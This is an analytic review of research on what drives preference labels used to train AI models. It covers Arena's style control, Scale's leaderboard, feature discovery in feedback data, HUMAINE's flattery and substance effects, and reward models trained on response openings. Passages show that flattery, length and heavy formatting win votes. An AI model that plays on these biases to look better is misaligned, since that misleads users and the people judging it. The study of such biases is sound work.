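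The coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111 when length is left out. Longer responses tend to contain more lists, so the number of lists partly stands in for length. Length may likewise stand in for something LMSYS did not measure, such as completeness. Explaining the reasoning behind an answer, for example, can make a response both longer and better. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and said it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

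Style control changed many models' positions in the overall ranking:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained more from the control for formatting than from the control for length, even though length has by far the largest coefficient. How far a model moves in the ranking also depends on how much its style differs from its rivals' and how close their scores are. LMSYS names Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but it was sixth overall with and without the controls, and on hard prompts it rose only from fourth to third.

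The adjusted ranking measures substance imperfectly. If a model's answers are longer because they include an exception the user needs to know about, subtracting the effect of length removes some of the credit for including it. The method also doesn't identify which part of a response produced the effect. If a response with ten bold phrases wins, any number of those phrases, including none, could have influenced the rater.

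In 2025, Arena tested a version of the regression that also included the number of emojis and the tone of the responses, which Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classified on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. In this version, Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative ones beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me". These appear to be raw win rates, so they may partly reflect which models tend to write cheerfully.

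The regression now also corrects for biases unrelated to style. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in March 2026 the site began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. In these comparisons, voters favoured the response on the left and models from the same company as the model that had answered earlier in the chat. When Arena started counting these votes on 12 May, it added a term for each bias.

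Arena still maintains a style-controlled text ranking. In 2026, andreferretti reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that a top-ten model was missing from the published data, and Arena's staff updated the data by hand.

### Votes in the middle of a chat

Scale AI, which sells labelled data to AI developers, runs a similar leaderboard with a more controlled group of voters. The company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application for verified users, each limited to one account. The application occasionally prompts users to compare their current model with a randomly chosen opponent. Users can skip the comparison, but only before seeing the responses.

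Length strongly predicted the choice here too. The left-hand response won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These raw figures don't correct for any tendency of better models to write more. Scale then fitted a regression like Arena's, with terms for differences in length, formatting and loading time, and for which model the user had already been talking to. Users still preferred longer and more heavily formatted responses.

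Users also preferred responses that took longer to load. Scale suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thinking, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. If the delay itself wins votes, the label partly reflects something outside the text. A reward model trained on the text could then fit those votes only by rewarding some other feature of the winning responses.

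When Scale controlled for all three features, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. OpenAI's o3 rose from ninth to fifth when Scale controlled only for formatting, but returned to ninth when Scale controlled for all three. The system through which Scale accessed o3 often returned unformatted text, which Scale showed to users unchanged, so o3 probably lost votes for a partly technical reason.

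Almost 89% of Scale's users had a college degree, and about 60% took part in three comparisons or fewer. The preference for long, formatted responses therefore isn't limited to anonymous visitors or frequent voters.

### Finding features without naming them first

Arena and Scale could only detect the features they chose to count, whereas *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) derived its features from the data.

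The researchers converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other to represent how the two responses differed. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs this difference from only a few internal features. The network had 32 features but could use only four on average for each pair of responses. This limit encourages each feature to represent one recognisable kind of difference, such as the use of emojis.

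For each feature, a language model looked at five pairs in which the feature was strong and described how the responses differed. Another model checked the description against 300 other pairs, and the researchers discarded features whose descriptions failed. They then measured how well each remaining feature predicted the label, holding the difference in length fixed.

They applied the method to seven data sets. The table shows some results from five of them, and the other two were PKU-SafeRLHF and a mixture called Tulu 3. HH-RLHF is the data that Bai and colleagues collected. In Community Alignment, a single model wrote responses meant to express diverse values.

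| Data set | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Gives no opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Offers practical steps over mindset advice | +17 | 15% |
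| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

The researchers compared these features with a reward model trained on the same data to see how much of the label the features capture. The features had an average AUC of 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Across the data sets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing and 84% of the full embeddings' improvement.

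So about four differences per pair account for most of what a reward model can predict. This is good evidence that a short list of properties can predict preferences fairly well, but it doesn't show that a few passages can, because refusing a request or answering it directly is usually a property of the whole response. The reward model is also far from perfect, so accounting for two-thirds of its improvement explains much less than two-thirds of the reasons behind the labels.

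The method is also poorly suited to detecting whether an answer is correct. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively right answers, such as maths and coding problems. They explain in the 2026 conference version that correctness may dominate the labels for these questions, and that embeddings probably don't capture it.

The sustainability result is a reason not to read these features as causes. Most of the prompts had nothing to do with the environment, so raters were probably rejecting responses that mentioned sustainability for being off topic, and digressions on other subjects might have done just as badly. Hostility to environmental concerns is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the people who labelled Community Alignment described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

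More worryingly, many of the refusals that Arena voters penalized were appropriate responses to toxic requests, and the voters chose the response that complied. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on such pairs and recalculated the ranking, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points. A single feature can therefore greatly affect a ranking even if it is absent from most pairs.

Raters in different data sets often wanted opposite things, so a list of features that win votes in one data set may be misleading for another. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters liked an informal tone, but PRISM's raters disliked it more than any other feature in the comparison. Raters also disagreed within data sets. In Community Alignment, they strongly preferred bullet points to paragraphs overall, but the researchers estimate that 18% of them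 preferred paragraphs.

### The same votes through other measures

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured a prepared list of traits, though their software can also search for new ones. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which response in each pair showed more of a trait, such as confidence, and checked how often people had chosen that response. They combined two quantities into a measure called strength:

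Strength = (2p − 1) × r

Here r is the share of pairs in which one response shows more of the trait, and p is the share of those pairs in which people preferred that response. If one response shows more of a trait in half of the pairs, and people prefer that response in 60% of those pairs, the trait's strength is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

In 10,000 Arena conversations from 2024, the strongest traits were structured formatting (strength 0.17) and verbosity (0.16). Factual correctness, as judged by Gemini, came next at 0.11, and confident statements scored 0.10. Refusing to answer scored only −0.05.

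That result agrees closely with the 31-point penalty for refusals. Refusals distinguished the two responses in about 16% of the pairs in the analysis by Movva and colleagues, and −0.31 × 0.16 is about −0.05. A refusal has a large effect on the few pairs that contain one, while formatting has a smaller effect on far more pairs. A conspicuous passage could likewise decide the few comparisons in which it appears and still explain little of the data set as a whole.

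Findeis and colleagues also compared different kinds of raters on MultiPref, which has 10,000 response pairs, each with two expert labels, two non-expert labels and one from GPT-4 Turbo. The preference for verbosity had a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. The preference for formatting was also weakest for experts and strongest for GPT-4 Turbo. Expertise seems to weaken these preferences without removing them.

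In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tried to predict choices mainly from qualities that sound more like substance. They assembled 1.3 million preferences between long answers to questions. Most come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where an answer counts as preferred if it was posted later than another but still scored higher. The voters may never have compared the two answers directly.

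The researchers used language models and simpler tools to score a sample of about 5,000 response pairs on nine qualities, then used the score differences within each pair to predict the preference label. Coherence had the largest weight (0.59), followed by completeness (0.41). Factuality had a weight of only 0.05, and relevance had a weight of −0.31.

The scores for coherence, completeness and relevance came from AI, and answers that score well on one probably score well on the others. When features overlap this much, a regression can give one a large positive weight and another a negative one, even if each goes with winning when considered separately. The regression therefore doesn't show that people dislike relevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that long-winded answers may score well on relevance and still lose. The small weight for factuality could mean that voters didn't check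 the facts, or that the automatic fact-checker was unreliable.

The nine qualities predicted 68% of choices correctly. GPT-4o, which read both answers in full, predicted 69%. Adding descriptions of the nine qualities to its instructions raised its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Simple summaries of a response can evidently predict choices about as well as a general-purpose AI judge, although both methods get about three in ten wrong.

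### Evidence that people reward substance

Prolific takes a more favourable view of human raters in its report on HUMAINE. Participants from Britain and the United States talk to two anonymous models about a subject they choose, then pick the better one. The data up to June 2026 include 50,769 decisive votes on 51 models.

The company divided some of the wins into two types. In a "taste win", the more effective answer wins without being longer or more flattering. In a "cheap win", the less effective answer wins and is longer or more flattering. There were 2.49 taste wins for every cheap win.

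This ratio covers only part of the data. Prolific also reports that the share of contests decided by surface features rose from 6.6% in mid-2025 towards 9% in 2026, while the gap between taste wins and cheap wins shrank from about 10 percentage points to 6. If those contests are the cheap wins, the two types together make up only about a quarter of all votes, and the ratio of taste wins to cheap wins fell from about 2.5 to 1.7. Prolific attributes the change to closer competition, because surface features decide more contests when the two models are about equally useful.

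The two types also seem to be defined asymmetrically, in a way that favours substance to some extent. If two answers are equally long and equally flattering, a win for the more effective one appears to count as a taste win, but a win for the less effective one doesn't count as a cheap win.

Prolific's regressions are more informative. They give odds ratios, which show how much a response's odds of being chosen multiply when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than the other response. An odds ratio of 1 means the feature has no effect, and a ratio of 1.28 raises a 50% chance of being chosen to 56%.

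| Feature | All votes pooled | Model strength held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Achieves the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Flattery | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 |

In HUMAINE, with model strength held fixed, substance has a clearly larger effect than flattery, and longer answers do slightly worse. Arena's 2024 result for length was sharply different. Longer answers did better, with a coefficient of 0.249 (an odds ratio of 1.28), which is about the same as the effect of achieving the user's goal in HUMAINE.

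Several things could explain the difference. People in HUMAINE judge a whole conversation, and long answers at every turn may become tiresome. Models have also changed since 2024. Longer answers then may often have been more complete, whereas in HUMAINE length has almost no correlation with achieving the user's goal (−0.02). The question remains open because nobody has yet applied the same measures to both sets of votes, and Broukhim and colleagues found that longer responses scored higher in text and audio.

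### Why flattery looks stronger when votes are pooled

The odds ratio for flattery drops from 1.33 to 1.12 when Prolific takes account of which models were competing. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a strong model beats a weak one 70% of the time, whatever either of them writes, and the strong model gives the more flattering answer in 80% of contests. The more flattering answer then wins

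0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of contests

Flattery appears to win votes but has no effect on them. Comparing only contests between these two models would show this, because the strong model wins 70% of the time whether or not its answer is more flattering.

Prolific says that weak models which happen to be flattering account for about 60% of the pooled effect. The 60% figure is right on a logarithmic scale, but the explanation seems backwards. If the weak model in the example gave the more flattering answer in 80% of contests, the more flattering answer would win only 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 38% of them. Pooling exaggerates the effect of flattery only if the stronger models are the more flattering ones, at least according to the scores Prolific used.

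Holding model strength fixed can also hide some of flattery's effect. If a model flatters users in every conversation and wins votes by doing so, the regression counts that advantage as part of the model's strength. The 1.12 figure captures only the effect of a model being more or less flattering than it usually is. The full effect could be larger, and the coefficients in Arena's style control could understate the effects of style for the same reason.

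AI judges scored the content in HUMAINE, and they may have given well-presented answers too much credit for achieving the user's goal. If so, some of the raters' apparent preference for substance is really a preference for presentation. GPT-4 Turbo strongly preferred verbose and formatted answers in MultiPref, which suggests that this is a realistic concern. Random errors in the scores would generally make each feature look less important than it is.

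Prolific's other results suggest that voters respond to more than correctness. The odds ratio was 1.31 for engaging answers and 1.21 for answers that dealt with the user's particular situation. Answers with well-calibrated confidence did slightly worse than others, at 0.91. This fits Hosking and colleagues' finding that an assertive tone can hide errors.

### A limit of about 66%

The features of the conversations predicted the winner about 66% of the time. Prolific tried to improve on this by having an AI judge read both conversations and predict the winner, and by giving the judge examples of the same person's earlier reasoning, but accuracy changed by only about a point. It also asked a language model to explain a set of choices and turned the explanations into new features. When Prolific scored those features without revealing who had won, they made predictions 1.4 points less accurate.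 The explanations had sounded convincing only because the model already knew who had won.

Most of the errors came from comparisons in which the two answers were similar on every measure. Prolific does not know whether those choices are random or depend on something it did not measure. It plans to test this by showing the same people the same comparisons twice.

The company also suggests a link between the 66% accuracy limit and its earlier finding that a single factor explains 65% of the variance in participants' ratings. The similarity is probably a coincidence, because the share of variance reflects how closely a person's ratings of different qualities agree, while accuracy measures how well the text predicts a choice. Guessing alone would give 50% accuracy. Participants could also give perfectly consistent ratings that nobody could predict from the conversation.

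### Do voters read before they vote?

In an undated post, Surge AI claims that visitors to Arena skim two responses for two seconds and vote for their favourite, so models can climb the ranking with long answers, bold headings and emojis. Surge sells expert ratings, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

The post has no timing data to support the two-second figure. The raters in PreferRead took about a third of a second per word, so they could read only about six words in two seconds. If most voters really took two seconds, they could hardly judge anything except appearance.

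Surge examined 500 of the votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, voters preferred a response that said a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, although the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one has 117.

A 52% disagreement rate would mean that Arena's votes predict Surge's judgement no better than chance. That is hard to reconcile with the 73% to 83% agreement between voters and experts that Chiang and colleagues reported, although they belong to the team behind Arena and have their own interest in the result. Surge doesn't explain how it selected the 500 votes, whether its reviewers knew the outcome, or how it treated ties. Any of these could have raised the disagreement rate.

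The effect of careless voting depends on how the careless voters choose. If 10% of voters click at random, a model that would otherwise win 70% of its contests wins 68%. This makes the ranking less precise but doesn't favour any style. If the same 10% always choose the response with more formatting, the model's win rate becomes 73% or 63%, depending on whether it uses more formatting than its rivals. Surge mainly complains about this second effect, and Arena designed style control to reduce it.

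Arena's developers, LMSYS, don't regard all such preferences as mistakes. They wrote that people reasonably care about how a response is written as well as what it contains, and they published a ranking that separates the two. Surge replies that no correction can turn bad votes into a rigorous evaluation. That goes too far for rankings, because a bias that is the same across many votes can be estimated and subtracted. Surge has a better case about individual labels, because style control can lower the score of a model that uses a lot of formatting but leaves the vote for the wrong cake pan in the data.

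Using paid or expert raters would not remove the preference for length and formatting either. MultiPref's experts clearly had it, and so did Scale's verified users. Experts with enough time to check facts would probably catch more errors like the cake pan one, as the experts in the study by Chiang and colleagues did.

Arena could test Surge's claim by publishing how long voters took to vote after both responses had finished. A short time would not always indicate carelessness. If one model provides a requested recipe and the other refuses, the voter needs only a couple of seconds to choose.

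## How much of the label the opening predicts

If a few passages drive most labels, the opening is an obvious candidate, since raters in PreferRead seldom skipped it. One way to test this is to measure how well the opening predicts the label without the rest of the response. In the best-known test, reward models trained on only the first half of each response were often about as good as those trained on whole responses. But AI models produced most of the labels in that test, and an opening can predict a label well without being the reason for it.

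### Training on openings

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut every response in three public collections of response pairs (Skywork, UltraFeedback and RLHFlow) to the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of its tokens and kept the original labels. They then trained a separate reward model on each version, always starting from Gemma 2B, a small Google language model.

To test the reward models, they used *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a set of 2,985 pairs in which people have verified which response is better. The pairs fall into four categories. Chat pairs a good answer to an ordinary request with a clearly weaker one. Chat Hard includes well-written answers to a slightly different question. Safety tests whether a reward model prefers a refusal when the request is dangerous and an answer when it only sounds dangerous. Reasoning compares correct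 code and maths with faulty versions. Guessing would score 50% in each category.

The table shows the total scores that Qi and colleagues published. The last row is from a later experiment with answers written by Reddit users.

| Training data | Whole responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
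| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| Reddit | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

Differences of a point or so in these totals mean little. A RewardBench total should be the average of the category scores, but the published totals differ from that average by up to five points. The paper's main example is a small gain for Skywork at 40%, which becomes a small loss, from 75.9 to 75.2, when the scores are simply averaged. Averaging also changes UltraFeedback's small loss at 50% to a gain, from 71.1 to 72.6.

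The categories show larger changes. Each cell below gives the scores after training on whole responses, first halves and first quarters.

| Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 81 / 73 / 60 | 70 / 71 / 67 | 82 / 81 / 80 | 70 / 78 / 75 |
| UltraFeedback | 79 / 81 / 76 | 60 / 64 / 59 | 74 / 76 / 68 | 71 / 69 / 56 |
| RLHFlow | 96 / 93 / 83 | 45 / 46 / 41 | 67 / 66 / 61 | 60 / 84 / 57 |
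| Reddit | 82 / 81 / 77 | 60 / 64 / 53 | 79 / 80 / 76 | 56 / 55 / 55 |

With Skywork, Chat fell by 8 points at one half and by 21 at one quarter, while Safety barely changed. With RLHFlow, the whole gain at one half came from Reasoning, which rose by 24 points.

That jump probably has more to do with the model trained on whole responses than with openings. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports RewardBench scores of 84.9 after training on the same RLHFlow collection and 85.0 for a version of UltraFeedback, compared with 66.0 and 73.9 for Qi and colleagues' models. A stronger starting model could account for much of the difference, but the gap is far wider for RLHFlow, so cutting the responses may have fixed a training run that had gone badly. Reasoning scores are also easy to shift by accident. Half of the reasoning score comes from maths problems that pair a correct human-written answer with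 a wrong one from a model, and one reward model tested by Lambert and colleagues chose the right answer only 4% of the time. A model that was just bad at maths would score about 50%, so this one was presumably reacting to style.

A more basic problem with using RewardBench here is that the reward models trained on openings still read the test responses to the end. A high score therefore means that openings contain enough good and bad writing to learn from, but not that anyone could pick the winner of a test pair from the openings alone. In many of the coding pairs, the two versions differ by only one or two tokens, which could be anywhere in the response.

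Qi and colleagues also measured accuracy on UltraFeedback's own labels, separately for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Average accuracy was 88% with whole responses, 88% with the first 50%, 87% with 40%, 80% with 20% and 71% with 10%. UltraFeedback's responses average about 305 tokens, so 10% is about 30 tokens. At that length, truthfulness was the hardest to predict (64%) and honesty the easiest (76%). The paper's text describes training on shortened responses, but its table caption describes testing on them. Only testing on shortened responses would show how well the opening of a response predicts its own label.

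The same team then trained a chatbot on the shortened Skywork pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. GPT-4o compared the chatbot's answers with a standard set. Its length-adjusted win rate was 21.5% before this training, 24.9% after training on whole responses and 25.2% after training on first halves. Training on first quarters gave no benefit, with a win rate of 21.1%.

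### Who labelled the pairs

The labels in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) come from GPT-4, not human raters. GPT-4 scored four responses to each prompt from 1 to 5 on each of the four qualities.

Models produced most of Skywork's labels, although Qi and colleagues describe them as human. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the source of each part of the collection. ArmoRM, a reward model, labelled 73% of the 81,973 pairs, and GPT-4 labelled another 10%. The remaining 17% have human labels, but about half of those are safety pairs that Liu and colleagues put together using a rule that marks the refusal as better for a harmful prompt and the answer as better for a harmless one. Only 7,221 pairs (9%) have labels that reflect people's ratings of how helpful each response was.

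RLHFlow is harder to classify. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), from the same project, describes a related mixture of human-labelled collections and UltraFeedback, but the proportions in the version that Qi and colleagues used are unclear.

The Reddit experiment is therefore the paper's main evidence about people. It uses the Stanford Human Preferences collection (SHP), which consists of answers that Reddit users wrote and voted on. Qi and colleagues wanted to know whether openings were informative only because language models build each word on the ones before it. The RewardBench totals hardly changed until they had cut more than 60% of each answer, so the effect isn't limited to machine-written text. They also used a DPO-trained model to guess the users' favourite answer from openings alone. They report high accuracy even for short openings, but show it only as a graph. As in LFQA-HP-1M, however,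 Reddit votes are only a loose substitute for preference labels.

### Half a response with human labels

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) gives a clearer answer for labels from paid raters. It measured how often a reward model given only the first half of each response picks the one the rater preferred.

Developers of ordinary reward models train only the score at the end of a response, so the scores at earlier points are close to noise. At the midpoint, these models picked the preferred response about 53% of the time. Nikulkov added two penalties during training, one for intermediate scores that differ from the final score and one for abrupt changes between neighbouring tokens. The score at any point then becomes an estimate of how good the finished response will be.

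The table shows results for training and test pairs from the same collection. The last column is the first half's improvement over guessing divided by the whole response's improvement.

| Collection | Source of labels | First half | Whole response | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Bai and colleagues) | Crowdworkers | 66.1% | 72.5% | 72% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 76.1% | 81.9% | 82% |
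| Skywork | Mostly a reward model | 84.6% | 92.1% | 82% |

For human labels, the first half of a response provides nearly three-quarters of what this model could predict from the whole text. The true share may be higher, because a stronger model can predict more from an opening. With larger models, accuracy from the first half of Skywork responses rose from 63.5% to 88.9%, while accuracy from whole responses rose only from 84.2% to 93.6%.

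The second half of the response still mattered in all three collections. With UltraFeedback, Nikulkov's model lost about six points when given only the first half, whereas Qi and colleagues found no loss. The simplest explanation is that Qi and colleagues shortened only the training responses and tested on full ones.

### Why a predictive opening need not be decisive

The first half can predict most labels even if the rater gives both halves the same weight. Let X₁ be how much better response A is than response B in the first half, and X₂ the same for the second half. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. The rater reads both halves and chooses A if X₁ + X₂ is positive. Someone who has seen only the first half guesses A if X₁ is positive.

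How often is the guess right?

1. The total X₁ + X₂ has variance 1 + 1 + 2r = 2(1 + r), and its covariance with X₁ is 1 + r.
2. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation between the first half and the total: ρ = (1 + r)/√(2(1 + r)) = √((1 + r)/2).
3. After rescaling, the total can be written as ρX₁ + √(1 − ρ²)·Z, where Z is a standard normal variable independent of X₁. Plot X₁ and Z as the coordinates of a point. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre.
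4. The guess is A on one side of a line through the centre, and the rater's choice is A on one side of another. The angle θ between the lines satisfies cos θ = ρ. The guess is wrong only in the two wedges between them, which together take up 2θ of the full 360°.

The guess is therefore right with probability 1 − θ/180°. The same result in radians is

P(first half predicts the label) = 1/2 + arcsin(√((1 + r)/2)) / π

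If the halves are unrelated (r = 0), θ is 45° and the guess is right 75% of the time. Both halves favour the same response 50% of the time, and the guess is then always right. The other 50% of the time they disagree, and the guess is right only if the first half has the larger difference, which happens in half of those cases and adds 25%. Accuracy rises to 83% with r = 0.5 and 90% with r = 0.8.

The second half predicts the label just as well, because the calculation treats both halves the same way. Predicting the label from the opening with 83% or 90% accuracy therefore does not show whether the opening had extra weight.

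Real labels are noisier than this, but the formula can still be compared with Nikulkov's results. If some fraction of labels flip at random, both accuracies shrink towards 50% by the same factor, so the share in the last column of the table stays the same. A share of 72% corresponds to an accuracy of 86% without noise, and 82% corresponds to 91%. Raters who weigh the halves equally would produce these accuracies if r were about 0.63 for HH-RLHF and 0.84 for the other two collections. Those correlations seem plausible for text by a single writer, though nobody has measured them directly.

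### Where preference training changes a model's writing

Qi and colleagues offer another kind of evidence, from what preference training does to a chatbot. They compared a DPO-trained version of Llama 3 8B with the version it started from. At each token of a response, they measured how much the two models' predictions for the next token differed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(p_trained / p_original), over tokens drawn from the trained model

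The divergence is 0 when the two models make identical predictions. If only two words are possible, and the trained model gives them probabilities of 90% and 10% where the original gives 50% each, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the trained model gives 95% and 5% where the original gives 93% and 7%, it is about 0.003.

Across 1,000 prompts, the trained model diverged sharply from the original model in the first tokens, and the divergence then fell steeply. Qi and colleagues also had the trained model write the first part of a response and the original model write the rest. For the same total divergence from the original model, a reward model scored these responses higher than responses produced by blending the two models throughout. They conclude that the preference signal is concentrated in early tokens.

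The curve can be explained equally well by the opening of a response determining much of what follows. If a response begins by declining a request, both models will probably continue the refusal in similar words, because both are given the same beginning. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that a model's uncertainty about the next token is highest at the start and then falls, which leaves less room for two models' predictions to differ later on. The divergence would fall even if every label had depended equally on all parts of the response. This experiment also had no human raters, since a reward model did the scoring.

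### What could make openings predictive

At least four explanations remain, and more than one may be true.

The quality of a response's opening usually matches the quality of the rest. Cui and colleagues drew UltraFeedback's responses from 17 models, ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker Alpaca 7B, and a weak model tends to write badly from beginning to end. A good opening also improves what comes after it. Xiao and colleagues cut chosen and rejected UltraFeedback responses at various points and had the same model complete both. Even after short openings, ArmoRM scored the completed versions of chosen responses higher. The gap grew with the length of the opening, but by less and less.

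**Raters may stop reading early.** This might explain some of the results for people, but not those for GPT-4 or ArmoRM, which process the whole response. If raters did stop early, the first half should provide a larger share of the predictable signal in human labels than in model labels, but in Nikulkov's results it provides a smaller share. This comparison is only suggestive. Helpful responses in HH-RLHF average about 95 tokens, compared with 527 in Skywork, so the crowdworkers had less reason to stop.

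A rater can often recognise a refusal, or an answer to the wrong question, from the first sentence. That would fit the Skywork models' steady Safety scores, but such cases are too rare to account for much of the overall accuracy. Based on Movva and colleagues' figures for HH-RLHF, someone who predicted labels only from hedging or deflecting, and guessed on all other pairs, would be right about 53% of the time, well short of 66%.

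Some reward models may have improved with less text to learn from because cutting removed noise or misleading cues. Length probably wasn't one of those cues in Qi and colleagues' results, because they kept the same percentage of both responses. If one response has 400 tokens and the other 200, their first halves have 200 and 100, so the longer one is still twice as long.

Xiao and colleagues removed the difference in length by cutting the longer response in each pair to match the shorter one before DPO training. For a model based on Mistral 7B, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 12.9% to 24.7%. For a stronger Llama 3 model, it rose from 65.9% to 70.4%. But the Llama 3 model's ordinary win rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2%, and its score on a harder set of prompts also fell, so the discarded endings evidently contained something useful for training it.

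Some openings also point to the wrong response. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) describes a method for training reward models on partial responses that filters out pairs in which the openings favour one response and the full texts favour the other. Nikulkov found that scores often jump at the last token, when it becomes certain that nothing more will be added. Estimates for rejected responses improved quickly at first and then slowly. Nikulkov attributes this to the difference between wrong information, which can show early, and omissions, which a reader can't detect until the response has had its chance to include what is missing.

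### Endings and middles

The most useful comparison would be between reward models that see only openings, only middles or only endings of equal length, all with human labels. No published study appears to have done this. The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Quality runs through the whole text | Endings and middles predict labels about as well as openings |
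| Raters stop early | Openings predict best, especially for long responses |
| Refusals and misreadings show at once | Openings lose their advantage once those pairs are removed |
| Cutting removes noise | Training on any shortened passage helps, wherever it comes from |

Testing how well the second half of a response predicts labels could help explain why the first half predicts them. Suppose the first half predicts 85% of labels. That could happen if the rater weighed both halves equally and their quality correlated at 0.6, or if the halves were unrelated and the rater gave the first one twice as much weight. The second half would also predict 85% of labels in the equal-weight case, but only 65% in the other.

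A reward model might do badly on endings simply because they are hard to follow alone. A last paragraph that begins "This also works for the second method" means little to a reader who hasn't seen either method. Endings may also have an unfair advantage, since many summarise everything before them. Testing on responses that list independent tips would reduce both problems.

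## Asking raters for reasons and editing responses

Predictions from openings or visible features can't show which passages caused a choice. To investigate this, researchers can ask raters for their reasons, or change a passage and see whether new raters choose differently. Asking is cheaper, and several data sets now include raters' reasons, but people often give a sensible reason that had little to do with their decision.

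### What raters write

The chip company Nvidia has released two large collections of preference labels with human-written reasons. In one, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five raters compared each pair of responses and explained their choice. The explanations averaged about 100 words, and nearly all discussed both responses. The researchers then used a language model to check which topics the explanations covered.

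| Topic | Share of explanations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 77.5% |
| Correctness or completeness | 61.4% |
| Coherence or clarity | 30.3% |
| Length | 23.6% |
| Complexity | 8.0% |
| Tone, such as friendly or persuasive | 5.9% |
| Matching the user's views or writing style | 1.4% |

Only 0.3% mentioned an authoritative tone. Wang and colleagues think the low figures for tone show that their guidelines worked. The guidelines told raters to put instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. But the raters were justifying their choices to the people who had set those criteria, so the table would look much the same if the guidelines had changed the reasons raters wrote but not their choices.

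*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected shorter reasons from more than 6,400 raters for 40,476 pairs. Words related to correctness appeared in about half of the reasons, words related to coherence in about half, and words related to length in 31%. The share for length rose to 38% on coding tasks, which the researchers attribute to the instruction in the guidelines to check whether the code had enough comments.

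Keyword counts like these are unreliable. *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports correctness words in 13% of its explanations. The later paper reports them in 68% of explanations from the same data set, apparently using the same word list.

The later project's instructions also required raters to start by stating which response was better and to avoid phrases such as "I think that". This encouraged them to describe the responses instead of explaining how they had decided.

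Some of the guidelines required raters to choose a label based on a single detail. One example asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. An answer that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong should beat one that names England and gets both right. A rater who follows this rule will choose based on one word and can accurately give that word as the reason.

Training a reward model on raters' reasons might improve it if those reasons captured what decided the labels. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, a model trained to write the reason before its verdict scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while one trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0. This is weak evidence that the reasons don't capture what decided the labels, because learning to write 100 words of explanation is harder than learning to pick a response.

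*Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found that adding language models' explanations of existing labels could cut the data needed for DPO to as little as a third. But a model's explanation of someone else's choice is only a guess at the cause, and HUMAINE's model-written explanations failed when Prolific tested them blind.

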